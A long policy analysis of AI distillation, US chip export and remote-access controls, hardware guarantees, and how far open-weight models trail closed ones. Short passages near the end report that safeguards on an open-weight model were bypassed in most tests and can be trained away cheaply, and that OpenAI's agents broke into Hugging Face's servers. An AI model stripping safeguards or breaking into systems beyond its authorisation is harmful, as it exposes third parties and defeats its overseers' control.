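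American companies may be easier to sue than Chinese ones, because US courts can order them to hand over training records. In spring 2026 Elon Musk testified in his case against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. He said that using other AIs to validate your own is standard practice. Validation means comparing a model's answers with another's without training on them, which can look just like distillation from the outside. A watermark in the finished model would help to tell the two apart.

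The law is even less clear for a start-up that builds on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's maker had distilled Claude. The start-up's liability under trade-secret law would depend on what it knew or should have known. Now that the US government has publicly named six companies, their American customers may find it harder to claim they did not know.

Many critics object that developers trained on other people's books, articles and code without asking. In 2025 a US judge held that Anthropic's training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated ones was not, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Developers can answer that they never promised the authors anything, while a distiller opens an account, accepts the terms and breaks them. That difference matters legally, though many websites also had terms that forbade scraping.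 A developer that calls its own training fair use will also struggle to argue that copyright stops others from training on its answers.

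## Do controls on chips slow the spread of capabilities or redirect it?

Lawsuits and account bans rarely work against rivals in China, so the US government has tried to limit the hardware those rivals can use. Customs officers can stop a shipment of AI chips but not the spread of a technique or a model's answers. The government relies mainly on export controls, which require companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls that matter most for AI.

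| Control on | What it reaches | What it misses | State in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip sales | Shipments of fast accelerators to China | Smuggled chips, and chips China makes itself | In force since 2022, looser for some chips since January 2026 |
| Chipmaking tools | Machines for producing advanced chips | Machines already in Chinese factories | In force since 2022, with a stricter bill before Congress |
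| Remote use | Large clusters abroad that serve Chinese companies | Small clusters, and customers who hide who they are | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Weights | Transfers of closed weights abroad | Open weights, and answers from a hosted model | BIS never enforced its general control and has now removed it |

### From the diffusion rule to remote access

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, which gave many countries a quota of computing power. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, data-centre operators could apply for their own quotas if they met strict requirements for data security, staff and supply chains. The rule therefore made access to chips depend on how well a data centre could protect what ran on them.

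The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), as published by FR Tracker, also created a licence requirement for closed weights, citing the risk that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks or run mass surveillance. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg gives the threshold as 10²⁶ training operations, about 30 times what DeepSeek used for V3's final run. Open weights were exempt. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that closed models were also exempt if they were trained with less computing power than the most advanced published model, so the limit would have risen with each larger open release. An equally capable open model trained with less computing power wouldn't have raised it.

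No company ever had to comply. BIS announced in May 2025, shortly before the main deadline, that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

The Trump administration then loosened the chip controls for China. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences for chips like Nvidia's H200. Under the new rule, published on govinfo, it reviews applications for the H200, its equivalents and slower chips case by case. The seller must show that US customers won't have to wait longer for their orders, the buyer must screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what US customers have received.

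In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use two of its models anywhere in the world. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) links to a Cloud Security Alliance note about the letter. An online service can't easily check every user's nationality, and Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July.

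The letter fits poorly with BIS's earlier position. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had not treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export if they didn't download it. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS had also said that renting out computing power wasn't an export. A Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally rent them in Malaysia.

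The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 largely ends this for big clusters. BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, which is unusual. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule still doesn't treat rental itself as an export, but a company now needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries of such companies count too, wherever they are. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

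The same rule formally withdrew most of the diffusion rule, including the control on weights. It also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

### What the threshold still allows

"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, either in one data centre or across several that work as one. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 scores 15,832, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

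DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3's final training run, on chips with roughly the same raw speed as H200s. A cluster of 760 H200s could repeat that run in about five months, but would need almost 13 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations at the same efficiency. The rule therefore allows enough computing power to train a model like the best Chinese one of 2024, but not a leading one of 2026.

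Chinese companies could also rent computing power just under the threshold in several unconnected data centres. This would work well for answering customers' questions, since each data centre can run its own copy of the model, but it wouldn't help much with one big training run, because the machines have to exchange updates constantly.

### The bills before Congress

Lawmakers have attached three chip bills to the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands, where ASML is based, to adopt US limits on chipmaking tools.

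Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators released the combined text of the defense bill on 8 December. It was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected the bill to pass within days, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported.

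The bills on distillation had made less progress. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass House bill 8283, which would punish foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. An October proposal for guidance on distillation from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had not been adopted either. Guidance could help developers defend themselves but wouldn't penalise anyone.

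### How much hardware a copier needs

Someone who steals weights avoids the cost of training but still has to run the model. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that serving V3 and R1 kept about 1,800 of its chips busy around the clock. At that rate, nine weeks of serving used as many chip-hours as V3's final training run. A thief serving as many customers would need as many chips, more than twice what the remote-access threshold allows. A thief who only wants the model for a small team of hackers needs very few, so chip controls offer little protection against that use.

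Someone who steals a training method still needs chips to train a model with it, but distillation takes little computing power once a company has a good base model. All the exchanges Anthropic counted contain an estimated 380 billion tokens, as calculated earlier, which is 2.6% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. A cluster just under the threshold could train a model of V3's design on those 380 billion tokens in about four days. Reinforcement learning afterwards would take longer, because the model has to generate many attempts of its own.

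Distillation saves mostly on research. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went into experiments, with much less going into the final training of models it released. A company that can see a leading model's answers can skip some of those experiments. Distillation doesn't make a model cheaper to run than others of the same size and design. The company can train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, but it will usually keep only some of the leading model's skills.

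Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and uses 5,000 for experiments, 1,000 for final training and 4,000 to serve customers. If copying replaces half of its experiments, it frees 2,500 chips, so export controls that took away a quarter of the laboratory's chips would only cancel out the gain. If the controls took away three quarters, the laboratory would have 2,500 chips left. Training and serving need 5,000, so it would have only half of what it needs even if copying replaced every experiment.

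A Chinese developer that publishes its weights doesn't need chips to serve foreign users, who can run the model on their own machines or on an American cloud. A shortage of chips therefore gives developers a reason to release weights, though probably not the main one. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee call open release a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese models.

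### Does scarcity make developers copy more?

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, November 2026). A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of chips because an American model answers a hard question once, and the Chinese team can then reuse the answer in training as often as it likes.

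The economic logic is sound because when chips become scarcer, a company gains more from each experiment it can avoid, while the price of an answer from Claude stays the same.

The documents show that Chinese developers distil American models, but not that they would do it less if they had more chips. For example, researchers in Shanghai collected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. Researchers in countries not subject to chip controls also distil other developers' models. Musk testified that xAI, which has one of the world's largest clusters, had partly distilled OpenAI's models. Alibaba, a major cloud company that presumably has more chips than Moonshot or Zhipu, copied the most in Anthropic's counts. If a shortage of chips were the main motive, one would expect the smaller companies to copy the most.

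Chip scarcity probably adds to an already strong incentive to distill. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed.

### Does scarcity limit what copying yields?

The best evidence so far is in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot normally puts out a major release about every six months. People familiar with the company say it expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power abroad. This suggests that training on answers copied from other models can't replace chips.

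Z.AI (Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The company seems to need both chips and answers copied from other models, at least for its largest model.

These accounts come from unnamed sources, and the delay Moonshot expects hasn't happened yet. Chinese companies may also find ways around the rule. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three to four times as large. A chip shortage gives developers more reason to do this kind of work, and others can learn from the design if Z.AI publishes it.

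Early signs suggest that the rule has affected the rental market. Asian data centres have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, to $7.19 an hour. AI shares also fell sharply in November, so the loss of Chinese customers may not be the only reason the price fell.

China's own chip production is the other limit. A senior US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. On paper, a 910C has about 80% of the H200's raw speed, so 600,000 of them would equal roughly 480,000 H200s. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had already shipped six million of its newer Blackwell chips. Huawei's plan is over a year old and actual output may be very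 different, but production would have to be many times higher to make imports unimportant.

Chip controls seem to slow the training and serving of large models more than they slow copying. Controls on chipmaking tools take longer to have an effect, because they limit how many chips China can make for itself several years from now.

### Where is the chip?

Smugglers can get around a ban on sales. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Location checks would help BIS notice when a chip licensed for one country turns up in another.

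A simple way to check a chip's location is to measure how fast it replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because that is how far light travels through a vacuum in 5 milliseconds. Singapore is almost 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of mainland China, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore this quickly isn't in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look further away. The signature prevents another computer from answering on the chip's behalf, as long as nobody has extracted the key.

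Recent chips need little new hardware for a location check because they already have cryptographic keys for confidential computing. Nvidia has built optional location-checking software. But the check can't detect remote use. A chip in Malaysia passes even if all its users are in Beijing, so BIS would still need to know who the data centre's customers are. According to The Business Times, the New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor for Alibaba, an arrangement that a location check would not have detected.

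### Guarantees built into the hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device. Each accelerator, or a group of them, would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, that can check and encrypt all data going in or out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the accelerator.

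A company could use the guarantee processor to prove that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, without revealing anything else about the training. The processor could also encrypt weights so that only specific other devices could decrypt them, which would let a developer run its best model in a foreign data centre without anyone there being able to copy the file. It could also require a valid licence to run, so a government could withdraw permission after a sale.

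The device would do much less against distillation, because someone copying a model this way needs only its answers. A limit on training could catch a very large run, but fine-tuning on those answers takes little computing power and looks like any other fine-tuning.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. An enclosure that a state can't open would raise the cost of every chip and make repairs harder. It also wouldn't affect the millions of ordinary accelerators already in use.

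Trust may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival states can inspect it, and they keep the self-destruct mechanism separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But they suggest that a chip could stop working unless its owner installs an update every few months. Whoever signs the updates could then shut down a foreign customer's data centre by withholding one. The proposal would let several states share this power, but a buyer would have to believe that the US would accept that.

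Milder proposals have already drawn objections abroad. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. Even buyers in friendly countries might prefer a slightly slower chip that no foreign government can switch off.

### Punishing the copiers

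Another option is to penalise companies for distillation directly. Under House bill 8283, the State Department would identify companies that extract capabilities without permission, and a committee of government agencies would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to export to anyone on this list.

Zhipu's record suggests that putting a company on the Entity List has limited effect. Zhipu was already on the list in September 2026 when, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Listing a company also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

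Treasury sanctions could do more damage by cutting a company off from American banks and customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened them in July and said the government was finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself, because practically every AI laboratory uses the technique. He expects stopping the fraud to slow Chinese progress but not end it. The distinction makes sense because investigators can document fake accounts and stolen payment details more easily than they can prove what a model learned from. Sanctions limited to fraud would not affect a company that honestly buys the American models' answers from someone else.

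### The case for selling more chips

China's government calls the US controls an abuse of national security. When US Commerce Department staff raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes the controls for a different reason. He thinks they give Huawei customers and money it wouldn't otherwise have, and push Chinese developers to write software for Huawei's chips. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) likewise argues that Congress should leave the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American industry.

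Supporters of the controls reply that the chips are too useful to sell to China. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the remote-access rule because America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Anthropic also wants tighter controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, blames distillation for roughly halving the American lead. Nvidia and Anthropic have opposing financial interests in the controls.

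Much of this dispute depends on whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or manufacturing capacity. If they lack customers, each Nvidia chip sold in China replaces one that Huawei would have sold. If they already sell everything they can make, each Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power. Under the January 2026 rule, sales of a million H200s to American customers would allow sales of up to half a million to China, about as much raw computing power as Huawei's planned output of 910Cs for the year. Moonshot expects its releases to slow if it loses overseas computing power, which suggests that it couldn't easily buy enough Chinese chips instead. That points to a shortage of capacity, although Chinese chips may also be harder to use. If capacity is the main constraint, selling more Nvidia chips to China would help Chinese developers a lot and hurt Huawei only a little. It probably wouldn't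 stop those developers from copying, since companies with plenty of chips do that too.

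## How long does secrecy keep a lead?

A developer's lead ends when someone else offers an equally good model, however they got it. Developers of open-weight models are the easiest competitors to measure, because anyone can download and test their models. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Current estimates put them two to ten months behind the best closed models. The range is wide mainly because researchers use different tests and different definitions of catching up.

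### Two months or ten?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight and closed models using a capability index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level.

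A lag measured this way grows until someone publishes a better open-weight model. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models with 337 points, but the lag had grown to 93 days and Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points. The lag also depends on whether one measures the developer or its open release. The Next Web reported that Moonshot released the model on 23 October, which was only 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached that level.

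On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. This definition is generous to open-weight models, because Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled test results and counted a model as caught up if it scored higher in just 5% of the recalculations. When a model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag was six months.

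Other researchers have tested narrower skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, both measured models' hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

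| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General ability, on the day the weights came out | About 2 to 6 months for several major models since 2024 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, models up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
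| Barry | Hacking, for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

A single model's measured lag can double depending on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on another Artificial Analysis index. AISI put the same model four months behind on short hacking tasks, but almost seven months behind on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, and Epoch AI thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

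In all these estimates, the lag begins when a closed model becomes available to outsiders. If a laboratory used its model internally for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months would mean an actual lead of seven. Closed developers sometimes withhold their best models, so the true lead is probably longer than most of the figures in the table.

In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American leaders by seven months on average since 2023. This is slightly different from the lag of open-weight models, because Meta made the best open-weight models for part of the period and some Chinese developers sell their strongest models without publishing the weights.

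There is no clear trend in the gap. AISI found that it had narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. Epoch AI found that it had widened slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

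### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how capabilities can spread quickly while the same companies stay ahead. They write the performance p that a developer gets from spending i dollars on computing as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where fₕ gives the number of operations the money buys and fₐ gives the performance a developer can reach with that many operations. Chips get cheaper and training methods get better, so both functions improve over time. This has two effects. The access effect is that any fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that any fixed budget buys a better model each year, including the largest budget.

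Suppose one company spends $1 billion on a training run, another spends $100 million and a university group spends $1 million. Only the $1 billion run produces a certain ability. If the cost of reproducing that ability halves every eight months, the second company can afford it after about 27 months and the university after about six and a half years. When the second company catches up to that ability, the first company, still spending $1 billion, can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, so all three have improved but their order hasn't changed.

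The leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget gains almost nothing on that task. The leader's advantage grows if it raises its spending faster than its competitors do. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023.

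In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that every developer learns of better methods at the same time. They later drop this assumption because the leading companies had largely stopped publishing. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Such secrecy slows the access effect for outsiders but does not weaken the performance effect for the company that keeps the secret.

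### A $100 million run, two years later

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast the methods improve. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on tests of predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles and other standard texts. Then they fitted a formula that relates a model's error to its size, amount of training data and publication date. A later date has the same effect in the formula as a larger model or more data, so they could estimate how much computing power a year of better methods replaces.

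They arrived at the same eight-month halving time for computing power that RAND reports, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If the halving time is h months and chip prices stay constant, a run that costs C today costs C × 2^(−t/h) after t months. For a $100 million run:

| Halving time | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 months | $19 million | $3.6 million |
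| 8 months | $35 million | $12.5 million |
| 14 months | $55 million | $30 million |

Cheaper chips would lower these figures further. Pilz and colleagues cite a study in which the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years. At that rate, the $12.5 million would fall to a little over $6 million in two years.

Followers save this money only if they learn the new methods or rediscover them. A company that still trained the way everyone did two years ago would pay the full $100 million. If the leaders kept every new method secret for exactly a year, followers would pay $35 million after two years instead of $12.5 million. A year of secrecy is therefore worth having, but pricing out a rival that can raise $35 million would take very good secrecy.

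The estimate covers only the first stage of training and ends in 2023, before reasoning models. It may also make progress look steadier than it was. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of computing power, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better rule for balancing model size against training data. Long quiet periods with an occasional jump can average out to a halving every eight months, but that average is then a poor guide to any particular two years. The gains were also much smaller for small training runs, so the table probably overstates the benefit to a university group.

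*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examines the cost of running models rather than training them. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten per year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, the paper attributes about a factor of three per year to better algorithms. At that rate the price halves every seven and a half months, which is close to the figure for training, although the two studies measured different things. Running the leading models, however, became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. Old abilities therefore quickly became cheap while the newest ones stayed expensive, much as Pilz and colleagues' model would predict.

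### How much of the catching up is copying?

Ordinary progress in methods seems too slow to explain how quickly some followers catch up. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight months, they would take 28 months to make up that difference. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with GPT-5's 150.

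Copying from American models and tuning to public benchmarks could each explain part of this. But Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and Moonshot's engineers may have used their chips better. xAI's Grok 4 was trained with an estimated 86 times as much computing power as Kimi K2.5 but scored slightly lower, so more computing power doesn't guarantee a better model.

Open publication has probably contributed most over the long run. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the rule for balancing model size and training data in 2022. If the estimate above is right, these two papers account for most of the measured gains in efficiency, and other developers could use them without stealing anything. Publication matters less for recent methods, which leading developers tend to keep secret. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such improvements were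 spreading mainly through people changing employers.

Rivals can also discover a secret method independently. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In 1973 one of them, Clifford Cocks, found essentially the same system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in the US in 1977. GCHQ's lead on that method therefore lasted only four years, although it kept its work secret until 1997.

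AI developers work on similar problems with similar tools, so their leads should be shorter. OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot both released reasoning models and described broadly similar training methods, based on reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. Both companies already knew from o1 that the approach was worth trying.

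The available data don't show how much of the catching up came from copying, publication, hiring or independent discovery. Researchers see a model's test scores and sometimes an estimate of its computing power, but not what its developers read, whom they hired or which other models' outputs they used for training. A single improvement can also come from several of these sources. An engineer might read about a technique in a paper, learn the right settings from a new colleague and use a competitor's model to check the results.

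A company can also substitute one route for another. Suppose it catches up in four months using copied answers and would have needed seven without them. Copying saved it three months, but a ban on copying wouldn't have kept it behind for good. Policy depends on how long catching up would have taken without copying, which nobody can observe directly. The restrictions of autumn 2026 may not help much in estimating it. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had shut Moonshot out of their models, and that same month the US restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad. If Moonshot's next model is late, outsiders won't know which restriction delayed it.

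### Why give the weights away?

A company can publish a model's weights and still keep secret much of what it would need to build the next one. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which also come with the training data and code. The non-profit Ai2 publishes both for its OLMo models, but most well-known developers of open models don't. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

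One reason to publish model weights is to attract users who improve the product. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to faster improvement, which brings more adoption. By March 2026, other people had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba also rents out computing power, as does Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model in December. In Teece's terms, that computing power is a complementary asset, so both companies can profit when models become cheap, whereas a company that mainly sells access to its own model has much more to lose.

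A developer that trails the leaders also gives up less by releasing its model openly, because customers who want the best model would go elsewhere anyway. Chinese developers have a further reason to do so, because the State Council has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

Some of the licences impose almost no conditions, while others set terms for large commercial users. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people modify it, sell it and train other models on its outputs. Under Meta's Llama licences, a company with more than 700 million monthly users must ask for separate permission. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. The committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large users to negotiate separate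 agreements. It also says the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

A new licence applies only to new models, so people who downloaded an earlier model can keep using it on the old terms. A developer may also have trouble enforcing a licence's conditions, because copyright in weights is doubtful in the US and the licence may bind only those who agreed to it.

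### What American companies do with Chinese models

The House committees' investigation describes the adoption of Chinese models in unusual detail, but covers only three companies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a Moonshot model, but this became public only after an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

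Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures don't include this kind of use. Chinese developers can therefore have a large influence in the US without earning much there. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the US, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

The committees fear that American companies will come to depend on these models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. That is a milder dependence than the committees suggest by comparing the models to Huawei's network equipment, which US phone companies spent years removing. A company that already has the weights can also keep using them if the developer raises its prices, though it would miss later improvements. Hidden flaws are a more serious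 worry, because a buyer may not know which model a product contains. The committees' recommendations include an initiative to build American open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models in a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

### The case for letting capabilities spread

Customers benefit because competition lowers prices. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In another comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28.

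Leading developers can argue that high prices fund the next generation of models. If a competitor matches each model within four months and sells its own for half as much, investors may stop paying for expensive training runs. Some of the low prices may also be temporary, since the House committees say Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support. But so far, customers still pay for the best models. Interconnects describes a balance in which closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and open models cut the cost of those tasks once they can do them.

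Researchers need open weights to study a model's internal workings without its developer's permission. Much of the research on protecting models also depends on open weights, including the experiments on reading a chip's workload from its power use and on recovering training data from a finished model. Pilz and colleagues point to structured access as an alternative, in which outside researchers examine a closed model under controlled conditions. This would avoid giving everyone the weights, but the developer could choose who examines its model and restrict what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

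Open weights also protect users from losing a model they rely on. When US export controls made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers went without it for almost three weeks. If a customer runs a copy on its own server, nobody else can switch it off, which becomes a problem when the model is dangerous.

### The case for holding some of them back

A developer that sells access to a closed model can monitor its use, improve its safeguards and ban people who misuse it. AISI stresses that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, Anthropic, September 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Zhipu, but the result is believable because anyone with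 the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing power.

Attackers already use such models. The committee cites public reports that hackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October.

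Supporters of open models answer that defenders can use them too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. How much models help defenders also depends on the field. Software companies can patch a flaw once they find it, but Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable biological model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

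Holding a model back also gains time, and Claude Mythos Preview is the best example so far. Organisations with access from April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Zhipu released a comparable open-weight model within five months. The delay helped those organisations, but smaller ones without access had to wait for others to fix the software they use.

The argument about time also applies to safety research. A company with a six-month lead can pause for three months to fix a dangerous fault in its model and still be ahead. With a two-month lead, the same pause would let a competitor overtake it, perhaps one that would have ignored the fault. Critics of secrecy can fairly object that nothing requires a company to use its lead this way. It could build a stronger model instead, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which it had done.

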